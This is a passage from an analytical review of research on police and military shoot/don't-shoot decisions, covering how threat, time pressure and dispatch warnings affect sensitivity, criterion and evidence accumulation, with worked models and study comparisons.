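Over the whole shooting task, average d′ was better with the shock (1.4) than with the vibration (1.1), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). Two other measures did change. With the shock, soldiers fired when enemies were about 40.5 meters away instead of 38.6 (assuming the distances are in meters), or about two seconds sooner at walking pace. Their average confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.3.

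Deciding sooner and with less confidence is consistent with a lower threshold for responding. A lower threshold would normally cause more errors too, but perhaps not in this task. A blended pattern is equally blended at 40 meters and at 38, so two more seconds of looking may have added little. Cutting 26 milliseconds from a half-second decision, as the Dutch officers did, may reduce accuracy far more.

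To study the effect of clarity, Cantelon and colleagues compared pure patterns with patterns at 65% clarity and left out the hardest blends. The average hit and false-alarm rates below are theirs. The d′ and c values are only approximate because they come from those averages, whereas the researchers calculated both measures separately for each soldier.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
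|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, clear targets | 82% | 12% | 2.09 | +0.13 |
| Shock, unclear targets | 77% | 27% | 1.35 | −0.06 |
| Vibration, clear targets | 64% | 11% | 1.59 | +0.43 |
| Vibration, unclear targets | 81% | 29% | 1.43 | −0.16 |

Unclear targets made soldiers more willing to shoot, with or without the shock, and this was among the clearest results in the experiment. Blending the patterns should make enemies look friendlier and friends look more hostile, so a soldier who kept the same standard of evidence would have fewer hits (enemies shot) and more false alarms (friends shot). False alarms more than doubled in both conditions, but hits fell only slightly with the shock and rose with the vibration.

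The formula for the best criterion explains only part of this. A lower d′ should make people lean further the way they already lean, but these soldiers appear to have switched from leaning against shooting to leaning toward it. Perhaps they let a figure pass only if it clearly wore the friendly pattern, and shot at anything that looked wrong. Cantelon and colleagues suggest more generally that soldiers fall back on rules of thumb when the evidence is poor. The effect did not depend on the shock, so something similar could happen to an operator who is in no danger but must judge a blurred image.

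### A weak test of threat

The lack of an effect of shock on d′ and c matters less because the shock apparently did not frighten the soldiers. State anxiety, scored from 20 to 80 on a questionnaire, rose from 31.2 to 33.0 in the shock session and from 31.2 to 32.0 in the vibration session. The two rises did not differ reliably, and both final scores indicate little or no anxiety. Cortisol, a stress hormone, fell by about the same amount in both sessions. Heart rate during the shooting task was higher with the shock, at 90 beats per minute compared with 83, but that could reflect general arousal as much as fear.

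Timing may explain some of this. The soldiers filled in the questionnaire in a quiet room about five minutes after the task, by which time a mild fear could have passed. The researchers also took every saliva sample in the morning, when cortisol falls anyway, which could have hidden a small response. Or the shocks may have been too mild. Each soldier tried increasing strengths until they no longer felt comfortable going higher, and the experimenters then generally used one level below the highest one tried.

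The small number of decisions is a more serious problem. Each session had 15 shooting trials, two for each of six patterns and three with patterns chosen at random. Each soldier's hit rate for clear enemies usually came from only two targets, so one mistake could cut it from 100% to 50%. With so few targets, the usual correction for perfect scores turns two hits out of two into 75%, so a soldier who never made a mistake would get a d′ of only 1.35.

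Testing 79 people only partly makes up for this. Judging by how widely the soldiers' scores varied, chance alone would typically move the difference in false alarms on clear targets by about four percentage points, which is as large as the whole effect in the earlier Army experiment. Cantelon and colleagues could easily have missed a change of that size.

The hit rates for clear targets are also puzzling. Soldiers shot 82% of clear enemies with the shock and only 64% without it, although all had learned the patterns to at least 80% accuracy beforehand. The researchers report no significant effect of shock on hits and no significant interaction between shock and clarity. But the published averages and standard deviations imply that a direct comparison of the two rates would be significant in a group this size, so either the table or the test may contain an error. If the gap is real, the shock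 made soldiers better at recognizing clear enemies, since their false alarms hardly changed.

Cantelon and colleagues also suggest that tying shocks to errors made the threat too predictable. A soldier who felt sure of a clear target had little reason to fear a shock on that trial. This may have weakened the threat, but it can't by itself explain why the two Army experiments had different results, because Gamble and colleagues also tied shocks to errors.

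### Threat without any hurry

de Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, ran a much better test of d′ and c, though without any shooting. Their 52 civilians looked for a patch of stripes that flashed up for about 17 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise that made it harder to see. On half of the trials there were no stripes, only more noise. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 75% of the time, which avoids the problems with very high hit rates.

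The color of a dot signaled whether a shock was possible. Shocks came at random on about 15% of the threat trials, whatever the participant answered. Participants had to wait four seconds before reporting whether they had seen stripes, so they had no reason to rush.

Threat raised d′ from 1.55 to 1.66 and hits from 65% to 68%. The gain is small, but a general loss of discernment under threat would have lowered d′. The criterion did not measurably change. Participants' hearts slowed more when a shock was possible, which the researchers link to freezing and closer attention. However, *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing* (Koppold, 2026) describes the findings on such slowing as mixed.

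The evidence that threat left the criterion (c) unchanged is more convincing here than in the camouflage experiment, because c did shift in the same task for another reason. Before each block of trials, participants did a short run in which stripes appeared either 20% or 80% of the time. In the main trials, stripes appeared 50% of the time, but c averaged 0.53 after the 20% run and 0.20 after the 80% run. Threat changed c by no more than 0.06 after either run.

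Threat also did not make people rely more on what the earlier run had led them to expect. This result bears on the Dutch researchers' explanation of the cannon results, that anxious officers act on what they expect. But these participants expected stripes, which could not hurt them, while the officers expected armed men, and people may well rely more on an expectation of danger than on a neutral one.

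De Voogd and colleagues list several possible reasons why threat did not change the criterion, none of which the experiment tested directly. Better perception may have left less room for bias, and participants with a higher d′ were less influenced by the earlier runs. The four-second wait may have strengthened the evidence or weakened the influence of expectation. Another possible reason is that the stripes had no connection with the shock.

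### Calling off a shot

Threat might also affect the ability to stop a shot already under way, which neither d′ nor c measures. Van Peer and colleagues could not observe the stopping time in their experiment with bursts of noise, so they calculated it. If a student typically shoots 390 milliseconds after a gun appears, and fails to stop half the time when the opponent lowers it after 145 milliseconds, stopping must take about 245 milliseconds.

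By this measure, students took about 10 milliseconds longer to stop when the noise was loud, whether or not they had slept enough. This result is fragile, because it was no longer significant when the researchers put back two students they had excluded for firing on almost every trial that required them to stop. They had good reason to exclude these two, since the calculation does not work for someone who ignores the signal. But restoring three other participants, who had not followed the sleep instructions, also weakened the effect (p = 0.089).

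*Does stop-signal training improve response inhibition and reduce shooting errors* (Rovers, 2019), a master's thesis that van Peer supervised, used an adapted version of the task. Rovers recruited 44 participants and later excluded some of them. Before any training, the louder noise made no measurable difference to stopping (p = 0.87). In this version, only half of the opponents drew guns, compared with 85% in the original, and participants pressed a second key to lower their own gun when they saw a phone. These changes may have made participants less set on shooting, and threat may slow stopping only in people who are set on it. Alternatively, the original result may have been a chance finding.

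### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what triggered the unpleasant event and how quickly people had to respond.

| Experiment | Trigger for pain or noise | Pace | Result under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannon, 36 police officers | An armed suspect, on some trials | About half a second | More false alarms |
| Pairs of figures, 26 soldiers | Either error | Up to 2 seconds | More false alarms |
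| Gun or phone with shock, 54 police recruits | Either error or a badly timed shot | Fast | More hits and more false alarms |
| Gun or phone with noise, 52 students | Either error | Up to 0.8 seconds | Faster shots, no significant change in d′ or the criterion |
| Blended camouflage, 79 soldiers | Either error | Many seconds | Earlier shots, no significant change in d′ or c |
| Faint stripes, 52 civilians | None (random shocks) | Four-second wait | Higher d′, no significant change in c |

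Cantelon and colleagues favor predictability as the explanation. They cite experiments in which random shocks made people better at withholding a response, and others in which shocks for errors made people worse at shooting tasks. Their own task alternated between clear and unclear targets, so soldiers could foresee some shocks and not others, and the two effects might have canceled out. The stripes experiment fits this idea, since its shocks were random and d′ improved. But random shocks also don't punish mistakes, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of unpredictability from the effect of being punished for mistakes.

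The penalties for each error do not by themselves explain why the results differ. In four of the experiments, participants were punished for both kinds of error. False alarms rose in two of these and did not measurably change in the other two. The police recruits in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* could avoid the shock by responding correctly and in time, much as the students could avoid the noise, yet only the recruits clearly shot more people holding phones. Patton's interviews suggest that participants' beliefs about the penalties may matter more than the actual rules, but researchers would have to ask about those beliefs systematically to find out.

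The strength of the threat may also matter. Van Peer and colleagues cite an experiment in which pictures of fearful faces, a mild threat, improved people's ability to stop, while signals they had learned to associate with shock, a strong threat, impaired it. The camouflage experiment barely raised anxiety, so its threat may have been mild. A fair comparison would need to test several strengths of threat in one shooting task.

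Newer studies do not settle the matter. Koedijk (2026) describes a virtual-reality test of shoot/don't-shoot errors among 32 Dutch military personnel clearing rooms, but the stressor was a night without sleep. Nieuwenhuys, Wadsley and colleagues, in *Tired and out of control?*, tested 24 people with and without threat after up to eight hours of sleep. The task measured how well people stop a prepared movement, not how well they distinguish hostile people from harmless ones.

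Time pressure is the explanation that best fits these results. Threat raised false alarms in three of the four fast experiments and had no measurable effect on the criterion in either slow one. The exception, the experiment with noise, is weak evidence against this explanation, because each student saw only about 27 phones at each level of threat, and average false alarms did rise, from 19% to 24% in students short of sleep and from 14% to 16% in the others. When people are hurried, a small drop in the evidence they require can make them shoot before they see that a hand is empty, but it may cause no extra errors when they have several seconds to look. However, the fast and slow experiments also differed in targets, participants and threats, and none varied both threat and the time allowed.

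## Short response windows and the speed of the decision

Fear and hurry are hard to separate in a shooting task because frightened people tend to rush. Signal detection theory can't separate them well, since d′ and c are calculated from counts of right and wrong answers, without response times. Evidence-accumulation models also use response times, so researchers can often tell a person who settled for less evidence from one who had worse evidence, even if both made the same errors.

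### How evidence builds up

Researchers who model shooting decisions mostly use the drift-diffusion model. It represents a decision as a running total of evidence that starts to move when a figure appears. Signs of a gun raise the total and signs of a harmless object lower it, but each glimpse is noisy, so the total fluctuates. The person shoots if the total reaches an upper threshold and holds fire if it reaches a lower one. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* describes the four quantities that determine which threshold the total reaches and when.

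The drift rate is the average speed at which the evidence moves toward one threshold or the other. It resembles d′, but d′ rises if a person looks for longer, whereas the drift rate measures sensitivity per unit of time. The model also has separate drift rates for guns and harmless objects, while d′ measures only the gap between them. The separate rates affected the interpretation of one experiment, in which the researchers smudged the objects in half of the pictures. Misses rose from 9% to 13%, but false alarms fell from 12% to 10%, apparently because even a clear phone looks a little like a gun. The change appeared as a stricter criterion in the signal detection analysis and as weaker evidence for shooting in the drift-diffusion model.

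Threshold separation is the distance between the two thresholds, or how much evidence a person needs before giving either answer. People who set their thresholds far apart are slow and careful about both answers. Threshold separation has no equivalent in signal detection theory, though it is easy to confuse with c, which is only how much evidence of hostility a person needs before shooting.

The starting point is where the total stands before any evidence arrives, on a scale from 0 at the "hold fire" threshold to 1 at the "shoot" threshold. A person with no leaning starts at 0.5. The starting point is the closest counterpart to c, but Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac point out in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* that c combines the bias people bring to the situation with bias in how they process the object once they see it. The model can separate the two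 because they affect response times differently.

The keyboard game's scoring can be used to check the estimated starting points. Players gain 10 points for a hit and lose 40 for a miss, a difference of 50. They gain 5 for a correct rejection and lose 20 for a false alarm, a difference of 25. Because a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, players should start closer to a decision to shoot, and their estimated starting points were above 0.5, as expected.

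Finally, non-decision time is the time spent on everything else, such as registering the picture and pressing the key. Researchers usually can't tell how much of it comes before the decision and how much after.

### The same errors at different speeds

For a person who starts at 0.5, two formulas give the error rate and the average decision time, without non-decision time:

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(drift × separation))

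decision time = separation / (2 × drift) × tanh(drift × separation / 2)

Here e is about 2.718, and the function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. The units of evidence are arbitrary, and the formulas fix the noise at one unit over one second. Suppose evidence drifts toward the right answer at 2 units per second for both guns and phones, and the thresholds are 1.4 units apart. The table shows the effect of changing one of these quantities.

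| Change | Misses | False alarms | Decision time, armed / unarmed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 5.7% | 310 / 310 ms | 3.16 | 0 |
| Thresholds 1.0 apart | 11.9% | 11.9% | 190 / 190 ms | 2.36 | 0 |
| Starting point at 0.6 | 3.1% | 10.3% | 258 / 348 ms | 3.13 | −0.30 |
| Drift rate of 1.43 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 373 / 373 ms | 2.36 | 0 |

Moving the thresholds closer together makes the person faster and doubles both kinds of error. This is the speed–accuracy trade-off, which *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off* (Duggins and Eliasmith, 2024) defines as the tendency for fast decisions to be less accurate. If the starting point moves toward "shoot" instead, the person shoots armed men sooner and more often, but takes longer to decide not to shoot unarmed men and shoots more of them by mistake.

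A hurried person and a person with poor evidence can make the same errors and have the same d′, but the person with poor evidence takes almost twice as long. So a fall in d′ under time pressure doesn't show that eyesight or judgment has deteriorated. Harman and colleagues similarly note that slowly accumulating evidence and a low threshold can lead to the same decisions as quickly accumulating evidence and a high threshold.

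Hurrying can also look like increased eagerness to shoot when a person already leans toward shooting. If the person with a starting point of 0.6 narrows the gap between their thresholds from 1.4 to 1.0, false alarms rise from 10.3% to 18.7%, while misses rise only from 3.1% to 7.4%. Their starting point has not changed, and c stays almost the same, at −0.28, but an observer who sees mainly the extra wrongful shots might conclude that the person has become more trigger-happy.

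When the Dutch police officers faced the cannon, their wrongful shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than their correct ones, which does not fit the simple model. If guns and harmless objects provide equally strong evidence, the model predicts that wrongful and correct shots will take equally long on average, wherever the starting point is. More complex versions can produce fast errors by letting the starting point vary from trial to trial, so that people sometimes begin very close to shooting. Alternatively, the evidence may change during the trial, with a sudden movement visible before the empty hands are.

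### What fear adds to hurry

In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, threat of shock made correct shots faster and increased hits, along with false alarms in the larger group. This looks more like a shift toward shooting than hurry alone, which should increase misses as well as false alarms. Lowering only the threshold for shooting would have much the same effect as that shift, because it brings the two thresholds closer together and leaves the starting point relatively closer to "shoot". However, shots had to come in time to avoid the shock, so some of the extra hits may be shots that would otherwise have been too late.

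Modeling of other threat experiments has not settled which quantity threat changes. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, people judged whether someone's actions were aggressive, with and without a threat of shock. Threat did not change their response times. Their starting points were closer to "aggressive" when the face was neutral than when it was fearful, and this difference was larger under threat. But the researchers call the result surprising and warn that starting points are hard to measure in their task.

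### Speed without threat

Time pressure is easier to study by itself. Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood (2023), in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, compared speeded and unspeeded decisions and fitted the drift-diffusion model to them. Time pressure shortened non-decision time and lowered the threshold, which means people stopped gathering evidence sooner. It did not change the drift rate or the starting point, so they gathered evidence as efficiently as before and leaned no further toward either answer.

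The shorter non-decision time suggests that some of the speed may have come without any loss of accuracy. A person who presses a key 20 milliseconds faster after making up their mind is no more likely to be wrong, but cutting short the first stage of looking could affect the decision.

In their second experiment, Biggs and colleagues varied how long people saw the images. People judged the threat confidently after only 30 milliseconds of viewing, and exposure time had little effect on how threatening they rated the images. Neither confidence nor threat ratings show whether the judgments were right. People can also go on thinking about an image after it disappears, so a decision can take longer than the exposure. But the result suggests that a confident impression of threat forms very early, so an operator's confidence is a poor sign that they have looked for long enough.

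Across four experiments in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, people required less evidence before deciding when they had less time. Threshold separation, which measures how much evidence they required, was 1.36 with a response window of 850 milliseconds, 1.10 with 750, and 1.04 and 0.99 in the two experiments with 630. Errors were also more common in the later 630-millisecond experiment than in the 750-millisecond one, with false alarms at about 30% compared with 11% and misses at about 23% compared with 12%.

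The lower threshold can't account for most of this. By the error-rate formula, narrowing the gap between the thresholds from 1.10 to 0.99 would raise an 11% error rate only to about 13%. The drift rates were also much weaker with shorter windows, which conflicts with the finding by Biggs and colleagues that speed left drift unchanged. One reason may be that the windows were compared across separate experiments with different participants. In the later 630-millisecond experiment, the researchers also varied the viewing distance, seating people 12 or 24 inches from the screen, while everyone in the 750-millisecond experiment sat about 12 inches away. Objects look smaller from farther away, which could explain some of the weaker evidence. But very tight deadlines may reduce the quality of the evidence as well as the amount people wait for.

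### Why officers feel they must act early

A police officer has no fixed response window, but an armed suspect can impose one. Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011) measured how short it is in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*. They recruited 24 participants in a tactical police course, most of them serving officers, and 30 criminal justice students to play suspects. In each encounter, an officer and a suspect faced each other ten feet apart in a classroom of an abandoned school, with pistols that fired wax marking rounds. The officer aimed at the suspect and ordered them to put the gun down. The researchers had told four in five suspects to try to shoot the officer at some point after the first command, and the rest to surrender.

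The researchers timed 159 exchanges of fire from video. When the suspect's gun pointed at the ground, suspects fired an average of 360 milliseconds after they first moved, and officers fired 380 milliseconds after that movement. Over all exchanges, including those in which suspects held the gun to their own head, the averages were 380 and 390. Neither difference is reliable, and each video frame lasted 33 milliseconds, so the result is best described as a tie. Officers fired first in 39% of exchanges, suspects in 49%, and both fired in the same frame in the rest. Suspects hit the officer about half the time.

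Officers tied at best because they had to recognize the movement before they could respond to it. Blair and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reacting to an opponent pressed a row of buttons 21 milliseconds faster than the opponent, but took more than 200 milliseconds to begin. They also cite tests of officers in Tempe, Arizona, who took 310 milliseconds to fire after a light came on. Moving the finger took only 80 of those milliseconds. When the officers had to interpret several rows of lights, the total time rose to 560 milliseconds. In that harder test, 9% of the officers fired when they should not have, and 4% failed to fire when they should have.

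The classroom exchanges were easier for the officers than a real encounter would be, because the rooms were well lit, everyone stood still and the officers knew each suspect had a gun. The researchers also discarded 23 exchanges in which the suspect fired before the officer finished the first command.

The same experiment shows that speed need not lead to wrongful shots. Officers shot no one in the 48 exchanges where the suspect surrendered, even though most suspects in the experiment attacked. With so few surrenders, the true rate of wrongful shots could still be several percent. All the suspects were visibly armed, so the officers had to recognize an attack rather than a gun. A gun coming up toward one's face is strong evidence of an attack, and when strong evidence produces a high drift rate, a person can be both fast and accurate. The Dutch officers, who had to tell drawn guns from empty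 hands on figures that had only just appeared, made many more errors.

Blair and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to shoot an armed suspect who is at close range and ignores repeated orders, but they reject a rule of shooting everyone who has a gun and does not comply. Their timings show how dangerous it is to wait if the suspect attacks, but not how likely an attack is, because the researchers decided that four suspects in five would attack. If only one in fifty non-compliant suspects would fire in real encounters, the same timings would support a very different policy.

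A safer response is to gain time, and the researchers recommend using distance and cover to do so. An officer behind a car door can safely wait for more evidence than one standing in the open. *Shoot or Don't Shoot*, the study of police cadets, cites another solution from a simulator experiment, in which officers who held their guns lower were less likely to shoot an unarmed suspect by mistake and lost little time. Raising the gun takes a moment, during which the officer can take in more evidence.

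### Stopping a shot

In the basic drift-diffusion model, a decision is final once the evidence reaches a threshold. Real shooters can sometimes change their minds, so a wrongful shot may also result from failing to stop. Biggs and Pettijohn (2022), in *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, gave people laboratory tests of self-control, followed by military training scenarios with realistic weapons. The ability to stop a response better predicted whether people hit someone they should have spared, while response speed better predicted how many lethal rounds they fired. Both links remained after adjusting for basic marksmanship and the number of shots people usually fired.

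This is a correlation, and people who stop well may differ in other ways, such as being more careful. But it suggests that fast shooters are not necessarily reckless. It also supports treating the ability to stop as separate from the threshold, which matters for inhibition training.

A wrongful shot in a fast task can come from a strategy of responding first as well as from a failure to stop. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers with carbines on a live range shot at about 40% of the targets they should have spared, which the researchers attribute to poor inhibition. But most of the targets on that range were enemies. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* argues that when most targets call for a response, people may choose to respond first and accept the errors, whereas checking first makes more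 sense when few do. In the model, a person who responds first has a starting point close to "shoot", and perhaps a low threshold too, but their ability to stop may be intact.

### Seconds instead of fractions of a second

An operator who approves or vetoes machine-identified targets may have seconds for each one. If evidence keeps arriving at the same rate, the model implies that even a little extra time should prevent most errors. The invented person with a starting point of 0.6 shoots 10.3% of unarmed men when the thresholds are 1.4 units apart. With the same starting point and thresholds 3 units apart, this falls to 0.8%, because the evidence almost always overcomes the leaning toward shooting. The person then takes about half a second longer per unarmed man.

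Errors caused by a low threshold should therefore become much rarer, including any that occur because threat makes people rush. This fits the two slow experiments on threat, in which the criterion did not measurably change. Small delays in stopping should also matter less. Van Peer and colleagues found that loud noise made students about 10 milliseconds slower to cancel a shot, which is trivial for an operator with five seconds to veto an attack. That delay could still matter if the reason to stop, such as a child walking into view, appears in the last quarter of a second.

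These benefits depend on the operator using the time. An operator given ten seconds may answer after one if they have a long queue of targets or a confident first impression. The decision can also be very short even when the encounter is long. In *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues found that officers gripped their pistols about 14 seconds into filmed encounters on average. The suspects had usually been talking to them for some time, but the officers had only a moment to react once a hand came out with a gun or a phone.

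Extra time also helps only if it brings new evidence. A blurred still image contains no more information after ten seconds than after two, and the soldiers in the camouflage experiment shot more than a quarter of the unclear friendly figures despite having many seconds to look. When more time brings no new evidence, people's answers can still depend on their expectations. In the experiment with faint stripes, people waited four seconds before answering, and their criterion still depended on how common stripes had been in an earlier run. A bias in how people interpret what they see may be even harder to remove, because each further look adds evidence biased in the same direction.

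## Officers told in advance that the suspect is armed

Police officers often expect a gun because a dispatcher has passed on a caller's description of the suspect. In November 2014 an officer answered a call about someone on a swing pointing a gun at people, and within seconds of arriving shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who was playing with an airsoft pistol. The caller had said the gun was "probably fake", but the dispatcher did not pass this on. Johnson and colleagues, who discuss the case, estimate from a newspaper's database that officers had advance information about whether the suspect was armed in about 55% of police shootings. The estimate excludes calls on which officers heard a similar warning and didn't shoot, so it can't show how the warnings affected decisions to shoot.

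### Taylor's dispatch experiment

Paul Taylor, a former police officer, tested the effect of warning officers that a suspect is armed in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020). Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, a summary written by a training organization for which Taylor taught, describes the design. About 300 serving officers from 18 US agencies, averaging 11 years on the job, took part. Each stood alone in front of a simulator screen with a laser pistol and heard a dispatcher report a possible trespasser, an unfamiliar man peering into the windows of a house. A third of the officers heard nothing more, a third heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and a third heard that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone.

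The screen then showed the man facing the officer with his hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he whipped his hand out. For half of the officers he pointed a phone, as if to film them, and for the other half a handgun, as if to shoot.

| Update before meeting the man with the phone | Officers who shot him |
|---|---|
| Appears to be holding a gun (wrong) | 62% |
| None | 28% |
| Appears to be talking on a phone (right) | 6% |

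Each row has about 50 officers, so these percentages correspond to roughly 31, 14 and 3 officers. Chance would almost never produce such differences, but because the groups are small, the true gap between officers given a wrong update and those given none could be anywhere from about 16 to 52 percentage points.

Every officer who faced the handgun fired, whichever update they had heard. With the usual correction for perfect scores, sensitivity (d′) is about 2.0 after the gun update and 3.9 after the phone update. The updates are much more likely to have shifted the criterion (c) than to have almost doubled the officers' ability to see what was in the man's hand. The hit rate was already 100% after the phone update, so it could not rise after the gun update. Taylor also noticed, but did not formally measure, that officers who expected a phone took much longer to shoot when a gun came out.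 These late shots counted as correct, though the delay might have been fatal in a real gunfight.

Each officer made only one decision, so none could learn from earlier trials that the dispatcher was sometimes wrong. But the results depend on one man making one movement, and a phone thrust forward like a pistol is unusually misleading. Even with no update, more than a quarter of the officers shot him.

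A second experiment, reported in *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (Taylor, 2021), supports the result. Taylor varied how 313 officers held their guns. All of them had heard that the suspect appeared to be armed. Of those already aiming, 64% shot a man who was only holding a phone (Wyoming Public Media, 2020), close to the 62% in the first experiment. Holding the gun lower cut the rate to 30%, about the same as for officers in the first experiment who had received no update, and slowed officers by only 0.11 seconds.

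A dispatcher's judgment also seems to influence officers after they have seen the situation. In research by Gillooly on calls about mental health or public assault, cited by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a call as high priority if dispatch had already done so. Rating a call is a much slower decision than firing a gun, so time pressure is probably not the only reason people keep believing what they heard first.

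### What a warning changes in the decision

Johnson and colleagues used the keyboard game to test how a warning affects the decision to shoot. Before each figure appeared, participants saw a two-second message about the suspect, who was always a man. On half of the trials, the message also said he was armed. The suspect had a gun on 75% of the trials with this warning and 25% of those without it, so the absence of a warning was informative too. The researchers told participants that the warning would usually, but not always, be correct. Once the figure appeared, participants had 650 milliseconds to respond.

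The first experiment tested 51 police officers and 102 students. Another tested 118 students and 100 officers, about half of whom received messages. The d′ and c values below are approximate because they come from the average error rates.

| Group | Warning | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone | Yes | 84.1% | 20.2% | 1.83 | −0.08 |
| | No | 78.0% | 14.7% | 1.82 | +0.14 |
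| Later experiment, officers | Yes | 85.5% | 21.7% | 1.84 | −0.14 |
| | No | 75.0% | 13.3% | 1.79 | +0.22 |
| Later experiment, students | Yes | 81.1% | 29.2% | 1.43 | −0.17 |
| | No | 67.1% | 18.5% | 1.34 | +0.23 |

The warning hardly changed how well participants told guns from phones. It made them more willing to shoot, so they shot more armed suspects (hits) and also more unarmed ones (false alarms). This shows a shift in criterion much more clearly than any of the experiments with cannons or shocks, because the hit rates were well below 100% and visibly rose.

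Johnson and colleagues found that a warning changed the drift rate in the drift-diffusion model, not the starting point. One would expect the starting point to move toward "shoot", since the warning arrives before the evidence. A correct warning made evidence from guns build up faster toward shooting, by 0.62 units per second in the first experiment, and a wrong one weakened the evidence from harmless objects by 0.57. Since both rates moved toward shooting by about the same amount, the gap between them stayed almost the same, which fits the steady d′.

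The starting point moved away from shooting, by about 0.07 on its scale from 0 to 1. This surprised the researchers enough that they tested whether the measure worked. They had 102 other students play one round that rewarded shooting and one that rewarded holding fire. The starting point moved toward shooting, as expected, from 0.497 to 0.535 when shooting was rewarded more. The rewards also changed the drift rates, so neither incentives nor information affected only one part of the decision.

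The researchers suggest that participants overcorrected for the warning. Several officers and students said they had tried to ignore it, which could explain why they started further from a decision to shoot. But they may still have looked at the object differently, asking "is that a gun?" rather than "what is that?", and so given more weight to whatever looked like a gun. The experiments did not test this directly. If this explanation is right, telling people to disregard a warning would do little good, because it may still affect what they see when they believe they have disregarded it.

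### Experiments that found no effect

Mitchell and Flin (2007) gave officers either a threatening or a neutral briefing before firearms simulator exercises and found no significant effect on decisions to shoot. Potts, Hawken and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual reality for law enforcement training*, also found no significant effect of a dispatch message. They tested 77 volunteers at a policing conference, about half of whom worked in law enforcement. The volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset and faced a suspect who held either a gun or a phone.

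The conference experiment was probably too small to provide much evidence. If each volunteer made one decision, about 19 people faced each combination of message and object. Even an effect as large as Taylor's would then have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of reaching significance. Reliably detecting a smaller effect, such as the rise in false alarms from 13% to 22% among officers in the keyboard game, would take more than 300 officers per condition if each made only one decision.

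Sample size may not fully explain Mitchell and Flin's result. A briefing that a situation is threatening is weaker evidence of a gun than a report that the suspect is holding one, because many people in a dangerous situation may be unarmed. A neutral briefing may not be neutral either, since officers in a firearms exercise expect to have to shoot. *Questions, Preconceptions and Reactions* (Barton, Vrij and Bull, 2002) examined what British firearms officers ask before a simulated incident and what they assume about the weapon. In that study, 47% fired when shooting was hard to justify. A briefing can make less difference to people who are already that ready to fire.

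The scenario also matters. Taylor's experiment showed no effect of the updates on officers who met the man with the gun, because all of them fired. A simulator exercise in which the suspect clearly attacks or surrenders would give the same null result even if the officers believed the briefing. So these null results don't contradict Taylor's finding, but they suggest that it depends on a specific warning and an ambiguous movement.

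### When to believe a warning

A perfectly objective officer would also use the warning, because it raises the chance that this suspect is armed. The formula for the best criterion then calls for less further evidence before shooting. This weakens Taylor's argument in Inlander's *Study*, a newspaper report, that the findings undermine the idea that officers can evaluate fast-changing situations objectively.

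Suppose one suspect in ten is armed, and callers report a gun for 90% of armed suspects and 10% of unarmed ones. Out of 1,000 suspects, 90 armed and 90 unarmed ones come with a warning, so a suspect with a warning has a 50% chance of being armed. If the invented officer, whose d′ is 2.82, considers both errors equally bad, the best c falls from +0.78 without information to 0 after a warning. The officer will then shoot 92% of the armed suspects reported to have a gun instead of 74%, and 8% of the unarmed ones instead of 1.4%. An officer who makes the best possible use of a good warning is therefore more than five times as likely to shoot an unarmed person wrongly reported to have a gun as an officer who received no warning.

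The same adjustment greatly increases wrongful shootings if the warning is worthless. Johnson and colleagues note that some callers invent weapons to get a faster response. If callers report guns just as often for unarmed suspects as for armed ones, a warning carries no information and c should stay at +0.78. Over 1,000 such calls, an officer who trusts the warning anyway and moves c to 0 will shoot 92 of the 100 armed suspects instead of 74, but also 71 of the 900 unarmed ones instead of 13. The officer can still tell armed from unarmed suspects as well as before, so the extra wrongful shots come entirely from trusting the warning.

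By this standard, the officers in the keyboard game trusted the warning too little. The warning raised the probability of a gun from one in four to three in four, a ninefold increase in the odds, so their best c should have fallen by about 1.2. Their actual c fell by less than 0.4. If they had adjusted fully and considered both errors equally bad, they would have shot about 37% of the unarmed men after a warning, rather than 22%.

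Taylor's officers shifted their criterion (c) much further than the keyboard players did. If the officers' d′ did not change, the rise from 28% to 62% corresponds to a fall in c of about 0.9. The officers had no hint that the dispatcher might be wrong, whereas the keyboard players knew that some warnings were false and got feedback after every decision. Whether the officers trusted the dispatcher too much depends on how often real reports of a gun are correct, which neither experiment measured.

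### Warnings under threat

If anxiety strengthens the expectation of danger, as the Dutch researchers concluded from the cannon experiment, frightened officers should rely more on a warning than calm officers do. This is untested for shooting decisions, because none of these experiments varies both the threat to the participant and advance information about whether the suspect is armed. The closest evidence is against it, since the threat of a shock did not make people rely more on earlier runs of faint stripes, but stripes are a poor substitute for an expected gun.

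Prior information can evidently have a large effect without fear. Taylor's officers faced a film that could not hurt them, yet the wrong update changed their false-alarm rate about three times as much as the cannon did, with both changes converted to z. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result is worrying for operators far from danger.

An experiment that combined threat and advance information would need to compare more than raw percentages. Suppose threat shifts the criterion for shooting by the same amount whatever people have been told, and by as much as the cannon appears to have shifted it. Taylor's three rates of 6%, 28% and 62% would then become about 10%, 38% and 72%. Threat would add 4 points after the phone update and 10 after no update. That difference could easily be mistaken for a greater reliance on expectations, even though threat and information act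 independently in this example.

### A dispatcher's warning and a machine's label

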